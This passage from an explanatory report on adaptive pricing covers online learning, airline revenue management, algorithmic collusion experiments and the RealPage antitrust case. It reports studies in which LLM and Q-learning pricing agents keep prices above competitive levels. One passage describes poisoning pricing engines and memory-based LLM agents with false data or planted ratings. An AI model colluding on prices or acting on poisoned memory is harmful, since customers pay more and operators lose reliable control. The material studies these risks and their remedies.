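The remedy is to occasionally charge a price that looks wrong. If the seller of the digital guide tries £8 for a day, it expects about 26 sales and gets 20. Without noise, that one day is enough to correct its estimate of the slope. The trial costs £50 in revenue, which the seller earns back in two days by moving to £5. If daily sales vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10, the seller needs about 12 days at £8 to tell the two demand curves apart with reasonable confidence. The trial then costs £600 and takes 15 days to earn back. A trial at £6 would have raised revenue immediately, but the seller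 can't know beforehand whether a higher or lower price will reduce revenue.

Harrison and colleagues simulate two remedies that keep the seller from getting stuck. The first forbids prices close to the crossing point. They measure lost profit in customers' worth, where one customer's worth is the average profit per customer at the ideal price. Over 10,000 customers, forbidding prices within 0.05 of the crossing point loses about 40 customers' worth, and forbidding prices within 0.20 loses about 7. The wider ban loses slightly more over the first ten customers, 0.8 against 0.6. Under the second remedy, the seller charges a fixed test price only when their confidence is close to the level at which learning stops. In its best setting, this loses about four customers' worth over 2,000 customers. But if the test price is the crossing point, the loss is 144, so varying the price helps only when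 the seller can use the new price to distinguish between the competing explanations.

With more than two possible demand curves, avoiding a single price is not enough. Den Boer and Zwart's method charges the price that currently looks best, unless it is too close to the average of all earlier prices, in which case the seller must choose one further away. This excluded range narrows as data accumulate. Den Boer and Zwart prove that the seller eventually learns the best price and that total losses grow only slightly faster than the square root of time. Over a period 100 times as long, losses would be a little more than 10 times as large, whereas those of a seller stuck at the wrong price would be 100 times as large. In *Bayesian Dithering for Learning*, Huh, Kim and Lin (2019) suggest that a seller with several products set prices at random around those that currently look best.

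All of these guarantees assume that demand stays the same, and none of them accounts for rivals who are experimenting at the same time. Experimenting is also harder to accept where a bad trial can hurt someone. A factory may reasonably forbid its robot arm from trying unfamiliar grips, but if the arm has already learned to grip too hard, the ban also stops it from collecting data on lighter grips. Trials on a test rig would provide that data, as long as the rig resembles the production line.

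### The spiral-down effect in airline pricing

Incomplete learning leaves a seller stuck at one mistake, but in airline revenue management, the practice of deciding how many seats to offer at each fare, the mistake can grow. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, describe an airline that uses past full-fare sales to decide how many seats to reserve for full-fare passengers. Some passengers would pay the full fare but take a cheap seat if they can get one. If the airline offers more cheap seats, these passengers buy them and full-fare sales fall. The airline then lowers its estimate of full-fare demand and reserves fewer seats on the next flight.

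Their simulated flight has 100 seats, a full fare of 1 and a cheap fare of 0.7. On average, 50 passengers who want only a cheap ticket arrive first, followed by 50 flexible passengers and then 50 who want only a full-fare ticket. The airline wrongly assumes there are no flexible passengers. It follows Littlewood's rule, a standard method that keeps a seat back as long as the chance of selling it at the full fare is at least 70 per cent, the ratio of the cheap fare to the full fare.

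If passenger numbers were always exactly average, the airline's records would support almost any decision about how many seats to keep back for full-fare passengers. Whether it kept back 95, 70 or 30, it would sell that many at full fare, even though revenue would be 98.5, 91 and 79 respectively. Random variation then pushes the airline's estimate of full-fare demand downwards, because the airline sees evidence of low demand but not of high demand. On a slow day, some of the protected seats go unsold, but on a busy day, full-fare sales can't exceed the number of protected seats once the cheap ones are gone.

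The best number of seats to keep back is 95. If the airline never updated its mistaken model, it would keep back 70, a moderate error. When Kleywegt and colleagues updated the model after each flight in their simulation, the number fell from 100 to the worst possible value, and the airline sold nearly every seat at the cheap fare. Learning from data led to a much worse decision than leaving the wrong model unchanged. In the terms used for the lamp shop, this is online learning, because each departure changes the estimate behind the next decision.

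Their evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, although they say some practitioners know the effect. The simulation covers 2,000 departures, or about 38 years of a weekly flight, so it is better evidence of where the process ends than of how fast a real airline would get there. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in the journal article of the same name, set out conditions under which the spiral occurs.

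Deliberately varying the number of reserved seats would only partly help here. An airline that reserved 95 full-fare seats on some flights and 30 on others would see very different full-fare sales. But if its model treats full-fare demand as fixed, the airline would average the two results and learn nothing about the flexible passengers. It also needs a model in which passengers choose among the fares on offer. A few trial prices were enough for the seller of the digital guide because that seller already had the right kind of model and only needed to correct its numbers.

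### People who gain from a wrong lesson

Loan applicants sometimes change what a bank sees about them without changing how likely they are to repay. Researchers call this strategic classification, and Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction. They used a real credit-scoring dataset to build a simulator in which applicants can lower their predicted risk of default by altering details such as their number of open credit lines, with a penalty for doing so. A formula determines how applicants react, so the simulator tests the bank's method, not how real people behave.

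They analyse repeated retraining as a defence and prove that it works under the same condition as before, ε < γ/β, with some further limits on how steep the loss can be. The bank then gets a classifier close to the best it could have chosen by anticipating the applicants' reactions. In the simulator, ε measures how easily applicants can alter a detail. A bank can therefore make retraining more likely to settle by relying on details that are hard to fake, though these may not be the ones that predict repayment best.

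These applicants want a good score from the current model, whereas someone who poisons a learning system supplies false data to change a later one. The stability results give little protection against poisoning. Farina and Perdomo's theorem holds however people respond, which would include sabotage. But it guarantees only that the model fits the data well, and a saboteur who supplies false data wants the model to fit it.

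False data do the most damage when they also stop a system from collecting true data. The pricing engine described earlier charges £20 or £22 for a lamp, keeps a profit estimate for each price, moves an estimate halfway towards each day's result and tries the other price one day in ten. Suppose its estimates are £76 for the lower price and £80 for the higher, and both are correct on average. One false record of zero profit at £22 cuts the higher estimate to £40, and the engine switches to £20. If each later trial at £22 earns £80, the estimate rises to £60, £70, £75 and then £77.50, and the engine switches back. Those four trials take about 40 days on average, whereas the estimate would have recovered in four days if the engine had kept charging £22.

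Limiting how much one day can change an estimate would reduce the damage. With a limit of £5, the false record lowers the estimate only to £75, and a single genuine trial restores the higher price after about ten days. But the limit also slows the engine's response to a real collapse in demand, and a patient saboteur can get past it with a series of smaller false records. Checking sales records against payments before the engine learns from them avoids that trade-off, but it can't catch a rival who buys lamps to make a price look popular.

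Manipulated data can keep affecting a system that learns from it after the manipulation ends. Suppose ride-hailing drivers waiting at an airport all go offline just before a flight lands. The platform records many passengers and few cars, so it raises the fare, and the drivers come back online to collect it. This would also work on a fixed pricing formula, but the fare would fall again once the drivers returned. If the platform also retrains its forecasts on that evening's records, the false shortage can raise fares on later evenings when nobody has gone offline. Correcting the live count of drivers would fix the fare that evening, but to fix the later fares the platform would have to remove the false records and retrain.

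A language-model agent that adapts through memory is similarly vulnerable, because text and ratings from strangers can end up in its notes. In the simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent learned from a high rating to favour refunds. Nobody had set out to mislead it, but a customer who wanted easy refunds could have given the same rating on purpose.

Telling a system to be careful is probably a weak defence. Even with no attacker involved, such an instruction restored less than a third of the refusals that the same group's coding agent had lost. An operator can do more by recording the source of each note and keeping notes based on customers' unverified claims out of decisions about money.

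## Do pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high?

If two rival shops both use pricing engines that learn from sales, each engine helps create the data the other learns from. Even without communicating or being programmed to cooperate, the engines could end up charging supracompetitive prices, which are higher than independent competition would produce.

Pricing algorithms often learn to keep prices high in simulated markets, which supply all the evidence in this section. Economists disagree about why. The algorithms may be colluding, with the threat of punishment keeping sellers from undercutting each other. But prices can also stay high because the algorithms have learned badly and missed a chance to earn more by undercutting. In that case, a firm that bought better software would have a reason to cut its price.

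### The standard experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built the market that most later studies use. Two sellers offer similar products and set their prices at the same moment in every period. Demand is smooth, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rival loses some of its customers but not all of them. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the share of shoppers who buy from the first seller is

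q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The 2 is the quality of each product, the 0.25 reflects how different the products are, and the 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing. Each item costs the seller 1 to supply.

Suppose prices are in pounds and 100 shoppers arrive each period. The competitive price is then £1.47, and each seller earns about £22. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about £1.93 and earn £34 on each. If both sellers charge £1.93 and one cuts its price to £1.62, it earns £41 in that period and its rival earns £18, so collusion has to make that cut unattractive.

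Both sellers use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. The table has one row for each state, meaning each pair of prices that the sellers could have charged in the last period, and one column for each price that the seller could charge now. With 15 permitted prices there are 225 states and 3,375 estimates. After every period the algorithm updates a single estimate:

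new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

- s is the state and a is the price the seller charged in it.
- Q(s, a) is the estimated value of all profit from now on if the seller charges a in state s and chooses the best-looking prices afterwards.
- π is the profit earned in this period.
- s′ is the state that follows, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in its row, where a′ runs over the permitted prices.
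- α is the learning rate, the weight on new evidence. It was 0.15 in the main experiment.
- δ is the discount factor, the value today of £1 earned in the next period. It was 0.95.

The last term allows the algorithm to learn how a price cut affects later profits. Suppose both sellers charged £1.93 in the last period, and one has an estimate of £600 for cutting to £1.62. It makes the cut, earns £41 and reaches a state whose best estimate is £580. The new estimate is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 580), or £598.80. The estimate fell, even though the cut earned more than the usual £34, because the cut led to a state with lower expected profits.

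At first, both sellers chose prices at random. In the main experiment, the chance of a random choice fell to about 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and 2 per cent after a million. Calvano and colleagues stopped a session once neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. That took between about 400,000 periods and several million, depending on how much the sellers explored. Both algorithms learned online throughout, although a formula determined what customers bought.

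To measure the outcome, the researchers used a profit index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Its average ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. The main experiment ran 1,000 sessions and averaged 0.85, which would give each seller a profit of £32 a period in the example with 100 shoppers. With the same settings, the index fell to 0.64 for three sellers and 0.56 for four.

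### The response to a forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues froze the sellers' learned policies and forced one seller to cut its price for one period. If both sellers had settled on 1.78, for example, the other then dropped its price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the cut reduced the first seller's discounted profit, typically by 3 to 4 per cent.

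The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment effective. A seller that cannot remember past prices cannot respond to a price cut, and a seller that gives little weight to future profits has little reason to fear a response. Without memory, the profit index fell almost to the roughly 0.12 that the coarse list of prices would produce by itself. With the discount factor lowered to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16.

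The memory test does not settle whether punishment kept prices high. Without memory, sellers can no longer punish price cuts, but they may also learn better, and either change could lower prices. A seller without memory has 15 estimates to learn instead of 3,375, so the same amount of random exploration tests each one about 225 times as often.

### Explanations without punishment

Several groups of economists have explained the high prices as a by-product of how the algorithms learn. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin attribute them to imperfect exploration rather than to sophistication in the algorithms. If they are right, prices should fall when the sellers explore more. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that Abada and other colleagues found this, with no collusion among Q-learners that explored enough.

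However, that result fits both explanations. Constant random pricing would also break up real collusion, because a seller cannot deter a rival whose price cuts are random. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, similarly argues that a collusive strategy is never the best response to a rival that prices at random.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes point to the update rule as an explanation for high prices. An ordinary Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged, which economists call asynchronous updating. A synchronous learner also calculates what it would have earned at every other price, given its rival's price, and updates all its estimates together. When Asker, Fershtman and Pakes switched from asynchronous to synchronous updating, prices fell to the competitive level, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) recount in *Algorithmic Collusion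 Without Deterrence*. But the learners in this test maximized only current profit, and *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes them as stateless, so they could not have punished a rival. The test shows that high prices can arise without punishment, but not whether they did so in the original experiment.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the two sets of algorithms explore differently, one mechanically and the other at random. Mechanical exploration happens when a seller's estimates of what each price will earn all start out too high. Each price the seller tries earns less than estimated, so the seller moves on to another, stopping once a price looks better than the remaining estimates. Calvano and colleagues maintain that sellers which explore at random do learn real collusion.

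Banchio and Mantegazza offer an explanation that needs neither memory nor threats. When two sellers charge a high price at the same time, both make a good profit and raise their estimates of the profit from that price, although either would have earned more by cutting its price alone. Their errors are correlated, which can keep the price high. Their mathematical analysis of a repeated prisoner's dilemma shows that this mechanism is possible, but not how much of the original result it explains.

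Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (*Management Science*, 2026) challenge the use of a forced price cut as a test. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the three researchers construct pairs of policies that produce the same fall and recovery in prices and make the cut unprofitable, although neither policy is a punishment scheme or the best reply to the other. They conclude that a proper test must check every way a seller could deviate. They ran this full check for sellers with two permitted prices, because with 15 there are too many combinations to list.

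### Checking every deviation

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a way to run that check with 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market, then switched learning off. Once one seller's policy is fixed, it becomes part of the other's environment, so dynamic programming (working backwards from the value of later states) can find the most profitable plan against it.

The researchers first confirmed the original result. Prices rose about 67 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, which corresponds to a profit index of about 0.86, and cutting the price for one period lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. But the best plan, which could include a series of price changes, earned a seller 17.5 per cent more on average than its learned policy. The gain was 10.4 per cent in five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule.

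These figures are hard to reconcile with the original paper, which put the average loss from not responding optimally at 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation changed one price at a time, starting from the usual prices. Their own calculation lets a seller leave those prices and keep deviating. If they are right, small gains could add up to the larger figure. Calvano and colleagues found an average loss of 1.8 per cent over all 225 states. With a discount factor of 0.95, a seller that recovered that much in every period could end up as much as 36 per cent ahead.

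Two more of their tests provide evidence against deliberate punishment. In the first, they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, and in 960 of the 1,024 pairs its rival cut its own price, much as it did after a price cut. Punishing a rise does nothing to discourage undercutting, though the two researchers accept that a punishment scheme may respond to any departure from the agreed price. In the second, all 225 states led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices in 914 pairs, so prices in those pairs would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same thing in 92 per cent of their sessions, and took it as a sign that the sellers had learned to resume cooperation.

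In the original paper, after a small forced price cut, both sellers cut further before prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues consider this hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point. The further cuts rule out a smooth drift, but the sellers had rarely visited states away from their usual prices. Many of the table entries for those states were therefore close to arbitrary, and following them could easily lead to lower prices on the way back.

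Every repetition of the experiment has produced high prices. Sellers seem to be only partly deterred from undercutting these prices. A seller would lose money from an occasional price cut but would profit from a planned series of price changes, which neither algorithm ever tried. A firm with better software could probably profit from such a market, though not necessarily in a way that helps customers.

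Prices and profits can fall sharply when pricing algorithms meet new rivals, but profits can recover if the algorithms are still learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs with learning switched off, and the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched their sellers with learning switched on, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Requiring a firm to change its pricing software might therefore lower prices for a while, but prices could rise again if the new software keeps learning after deployment.

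### Training time and the choice of algorithm

If sellers change prices once an hour, a million periods take 114 years. Calvano and colleagues point out that profits begin to rise long before training ends, and that firms could train their algorithms in a simulator first. The re-matching results weaken the argument about simulators, because much of what a seller's algorithm learns is useful only against the partner it trained with.

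Frick shows that other algorithms can learn faster. He used soft actor-critic, a method in which neural networks estimate the value of prices and choose among them, so evidence about one price also changes the estimates for nearby ones. Pairs of sellers using this method could settle on high prices within about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years if prices are set hourly. In 36 per cent of the simulations, the rival's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a cut usually raised profit, but typically by only hundredths of a per cent. Frick's main test covers only one-period cuts, so the same objection applies to it as to the original experiment.

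Many algorithms do not keep prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) let seven standard learning algorithms compete in all 28 pairings, including each against a copy of itself. The sellers offered identical products, so the cheaper one took every customer. After ten million periods, prices had reached the competitive range in 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB and in five of the seven with it.

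UCB charges the price with the highest plausible profit, given the evidence so far. It kept prices near the permitted maximum when competing against a copy of itself. It makes no random choices, so the two copies probably tried the same prices at the same time and seldom learned how much undercutting would earn.

High prices are hard to sustain when sellers offer identical products, because even a tiny price cut wins the whole market. The results of Bichler and colleagues therefore do not contradict those for Q-learners selling different products. But Bichler and colleagues' results make it risky to generalise from Q-learning to the software that shops use, which few outsiders have seen.

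### Sellers that run on language models

A large language model can set prices without any training in the market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices in the same two-seller market for 300 periods. In each period, a seller's prompt contained its costs, the results of the last 100 periods, and the plans and insights it wrote in the previous period. GPT-4's parameters stayed fixed, so the sellers adapted only through the past results and notes in their prompts.

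Both versions of the prompt led to prices above the competitive level. One included an instruction to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, and in some runs prices ended above even the monopoly price. The other included a statement that a seller can sell more by charging less than its competitor, and prices were lower than with the first prompt. Neither prompt included an instruction to cooperate or retaliate.

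Fish and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that sellers kept prices up to avoid retaliation. They restarted finished runs from an earlier point, replaced a seller's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and found that the seller then charged more. They also found that each seller's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. Because they changed the notes themselves, the first result shows that what a seller writes can affect what it charges, but it does not show that the rival would have started a price war.

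Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with the first prompt and 29 per cent with the second. Garra also tested three remedies. A warning in the prompt reduced the overcharge but did not remove it. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another active seller lowered them below the benchmark for that market. These results are preliminary because they come from a single model and a small budget.

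Whether language-model sellers keep prices high also depends on how a firm sets them up. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, sellers that read the full price history, including rivals' prices, and posted a new price every period kept prices high even when their products were identical. Other sellers read only a summary and, every 25 periods, set the probabilities from which the system drew prices. Two sellers of this second kind moved towards the competitive price. A regulator who inspected only the underlying model and its prompt wording could miss the difference.

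### Markets with different kinds of seller

Most of these experiments pair a seller with a copy of itself, whereas real competitors may use different software. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced one difference between sellers at a time, using sellers based on DeepSeek-R1. The language models adapted through memory, and the Q-learner updated its estimates except when it was frozen.

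| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in current profit | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one frozen Q-learner | 2% |
| One language model, one Q-learner still learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
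| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

Differences in aims, data and type of algorithm reduced the price rise, but a difference in model size did not. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the larger model led and the smaller one followed, which gave the market a stable pattern. The result for three sellers shows that adding a competitor does not always lower prices.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found that mixing models from different providers did not in itself reduce collusion. Each market had four sellers, run by the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT or DeepSeek model. All the sellers adapted through notes and a table of the last 20 periods. Four copies of Claude earned 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, four copies of Gemini earned 72 per cent, and four copies of DeepSeek earned 24 per cent. On average, mixed markets did not differ significantly from uniform ones.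 Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, tended to be more collusive than the corresponding uniform markets, and those that included Claude tended to be less collusive.

Together, the two studies suggest that differences in the software's goals or the information available to it protect customers more reliably than differences in who supplies it. Lee also found that Gemini, which did the most to raise prices, earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in mixed markets because they undercut it slightly and took some of its customers. An investigator who looked for the most profitable seller would therefore tend to identify a follower instead of the seller leading the price increases.

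In markets with four copies of GPT, prices drifted above the monopoly level, and so many customers stopped buying that the sellers earned no more profit than they would have under competition. A profit index near zero can therefore mean either that prices are low or that they are so high that lost sales cancel the sellers' gain.

### Forcing one seller to cheat

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether rivals would punish a price cut. They examined Q-learners, language models that they had trained by reinforcement learning, and language models that they had only prompted. For each pair of sellers, the audit works as follows:

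1. The researchers save a running market and make a copy of it, including every seller's history and notes and the random numbers that will settle later choices.
2. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price for one period, for example by 10 per cent. Nothing changes in the original.
3. They compare the rival's next price in the two markets. If both sellers charge 1.81 and the forced seller drops to 1.63, a rival that also moves to 1.63 has matched the whole cut, which counts as a response of 1.
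4. They compare this response with that of a seller that only maximises its current profit. Such a seller follows a cut part of the way, by 0.29 to 0.44 of its size, without punishing anyone.
5. They add up the forced seller's discounted profit over that period and the next four to eight, and check whether the cut paid.

Tran and Yu count a rival's response to a price cut as punishment if it is stronger than a profit-maximising seller's would be and the cut is unprofitable. To check that their method could detect punishment, they also audited language models that they had told to punish, and the method detected it in the pricing game.

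The table shows some of the pricing results. The price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. "Unclear" means the measured gain or loss was too small to distinguish from zero.

| Seller | How it learned | Price index | Rival's response | Did cutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | Updated its table, then frozen | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself | Updated weights, then frozen | 0.06 | 0.00 | Unclear |
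| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copies its last price | Updated weights, then frozen | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that often undercuts | Updated weights, then frozen | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | Memory only | 1.86 | 0.09 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | Memory only | 1.23 | 1.01 | Unclear |

The Q-learners punished price cuts, as in the original experiment. This result does not settle the disagreement with Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, because this audit also forces a price cut for only one period and does not search for the best plan.

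The two versions of Qwen3-0.6B that learned to charge high prices show why a price index cannot establish collusion. When Tran and Yu paired each version with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Yet one pair ignored a price cut, while the other matched it in full. The version that ignored the cut had been trained against a rival that copied it. It had learned that its own cuts would backfire, but no rival had cut first during training, so it had not learned to respond. A newcomer could have undercut that pair and kept the profit. Prices in both pairs hardly ever changed, so they would not have revealed this difference.

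Enforcement was also fragile. The version trained against an undercutting rival enforced high prices in only four of nine training runs. Even in pairs that enforced them, a price cut of up to 5 per cent was profitable, though one of 20 per cent was not. The model had learned to match its rival's last price, but not to start the price war that would have stopped the undercutting during training. In roughly 40,000 responses to an undercut, each run tried a price war only 5 to 23 times, too few to learn that it was profitable. When the researchers forced a price war in one response in ten, the model learned to start them, but mostly only in situations like those in which they had been forced. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to start price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience.

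Of the nine prompted sellers, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Others set high prices using rules that had little connection to the market. Multiplying currency amounts by ten changed the price index for six of seven sellers, although it should have had no effect. This suggests they were reacting to the particular numbers in the prompt. Several models wrote about price wars but did not start them.

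The audit also weakens part of the evidence from Fish and colleagues, who took a correlation between a model's price and its rival's previous price as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu still found this correlation when they told a language model to consider only its current profit, which removes any reason to punish its rival.

A second set of tests replaced the sellers with traders who know what an asset is worth. Each order moves the price against all of them, so a cartel would trade less than competitors do and share a higher profit. Q-learners went 86 per cent of the way from competitive to cartel trading. When the researchers forced one to trade more aggressively, its rival did not react, and the forced trader gained 23 per cent of a period's competitive profit. Learners that considered only the current period's profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, limited their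 trading even more. Random price movements had made some large orders look unprofitable, and the learners had stopped trying them. This restraint disappeared when the learners also calculated what their other possible orders would have earned.

Two copies of the language model Qwen3-0.6B reached the same result in a different way. Through training, they learned to order exactly the number that the prompt gave as the asset's value. In one version of the market, these orders happened to earn as much as a cartel would, but the model placed the same orders when it traded alone. The prompted traders earned no more than the competitive profit, and none punished a rival unless told to.

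The audit could miss a seller that punishes only repeated price cuts, and the models Tran and Yu trained were small. To audit a shop's pricing engine this way, investigators would also need the engine itself and a realistic replica of its customers and competitors, but the evidence from real markets consists mostly of prices.

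## What have adaptive prices done in real markets?

The effect of pricing software is hard to measure because firms rarely announce that they have bought it, and prices may rise for other reasons at the same time. Some of the best field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where a disclosure rule makes detailed price data public.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to petrol stations' margins after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. They had no list of which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. Two of the four economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article of the same name. The economists tracked how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly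 its prices responded to crude oil shocks and to local weather. For each of these four markers, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply, and they counted the station as an adopter if at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other.

About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were advertising the software. The timing supports the method, but the test could still misclassify individual stations. For example, a station without the software could have met it because a new manager started changing prices more often that July.

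Comparing adopters with other stations would not show that the software raised margins. A station might buy it because its local market was already changing. The economists therefore used an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but should have no other connection with the station's margin. Their instrument was the decisions of brand headquarters, which may help stations pay for new technology. They could not observe these decisions either, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy. The results would be misleading if headquarters promoted the software and, at the same time, changed something else that raised margins, such as the brand's general approach to pricing.

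In a 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent overall. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted and did not change if only one did. The estimates were higher in the version accepted for publication. Clark and Ershov put the overall effect at roughly 15 per cent. In markets with two or three stations, they put margins almost 40 per cent higher where every station had adopted than where none had. This figure is not directly comparable with the 28 per cent, which covers only two-station markets. The published abstract also reports that margins in these small markets rise only if all stations adopt.

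These percentages refer to the station's margin, not the pump price. If petrol sells for €1.40 a litre and the station keeps 8 cents, a 40 per cent rise in the margin adds 3.2 cents, or about 2 per cent, to the pump price.

If the software raised margins only by forecasting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations with no local competitor. They did not, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation. Clark and Ershov also report that where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to follow a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a rise. They compare this with punishment or price matching.

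The study cannot show whether any of the software had learned to behave this way, because a fixed rule to match every price cut at once might produce the same prices. The data also do not show whether neighbouring stations used the same vendor, whose system might have coordinated their prices. The economists could not force one station to cut its price and observe the effect, as researchers can in a simulated market. They state that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the brands or software firms. The German results are therefore good evidence that pricing software can raise margins in a real market, but they only weakly support learning as the reason.

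### RealPage and the data that landlords shared

The main American case is against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The federal government and several states sued the company in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants the following January. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) summarises the allegations that landlords gave RealPage confidential data on applications, new leases, renewals and occupancy, and that its software used the data to recommend rents to competing landlords.

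Some of the software's alleged effects did not depend on learning, so a system that no longer learned would produce them too. According to the complaint, the software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' rents, but it could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling. Suppose the floor is $1,800 a month and the ceiling is $2,200, and the software calculates ideal rents of $1,700 for one flat and $2,300 for another. It would recommend $1,800 for the first and $2,300 for the second, raising the average recommendation from $2,000 to $2,050.

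RealPage's newer product contained learned models. One predicted whether a prospective tenant would apply for a flat, and two predicted whether an existing tenant would renew. The product combined these predictions with other information to estimate supply and demand at a property. The models were learned from data, but that doesn't show that they changed while landlords were using them. Bisnow reports that RealPage has said its training was already backward-looking, which would fit scheduled retraining better than online learning.

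The settlement of November 2025 treats live pricing and training separately. In the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), "runtime operation" means anything the product does while it runs, including recommending a rent. "Model training" means analysing data to create or adjust a model so that it predicts better. The main limits are these:

- **Live pricing.** RealPage must stop using other landlords' nonpublic data. One exception lets a property with less than two years of its own history borrow data from a property in another metropolitan area, if its owner has nothing comparable. Another allows limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024.
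- **Training.** RealPage may use other landlords' nonpublic data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It may use their rents to train only one of the two renewal models.
- **Location.** The three existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas. Models trained on such data in future may not distinguish between places within the country at all.

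RealPage must also retrain its existing models on data that meet these limits.

If a tenant renews a lease today at $2,050, RealPage's software is not allowed to use that lease to recommend a rent for a competing building tomorrow. Once the lease has ended and the record is old enough, RealPage may use it to estimate how tenants across the state respond to renewal offers. The older data reveal much less about what one competitor is charging now, but they still let competitors base their prices on a model trained on data from all of them.

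Eleanor Fox, an antitrust scholar at New York University, told Bisnow that the deal was "a green light for a lot of collaboration through an intermediary". Her criticism has some merit if many landlords in one city follow the same model, even one trained on old data. The Justice Department responds that the age limit on data and the ban on local models make harm in any one rental market unlikely. There has not yet been much time to test either side's prediction against actual rents.

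The definitions would also cover a system that learned continuously. If RealPage's software adjusted its parameters each time a lease was signed, every adjustment would count as training, even while the product was running. The 12-month limit would then prevent it from learning from competitors' new leases, but the judgment appears to let it learn from a landlord's own leases and from advertised rents. In the simulated markets where Q-learners came to charge high prices, each seller had access only to its own profits and its competitor's posted price, so a ban on sharing confidential data would not have stopped them.

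A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. WSOC-TV reported in *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* that the state's own case continued. RealPage has argued that the federal deal leaves the states with nothing to litigate, but the states dispute this, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

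Renters had brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The size of a settlement reflects the risk of losing as well as the harm done, so it doesn't measure how much the software raised rents.

The government has since proposed stricter terms for one of the landlords, Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 flats. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a settlement, filed in July, that would bar Willow Bridge from using pricing software trained on other landlords' nonpublic data, however old. RealPage could therefore lawfully sell a product that Willow Bridge would be barred from using.

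### New York and California

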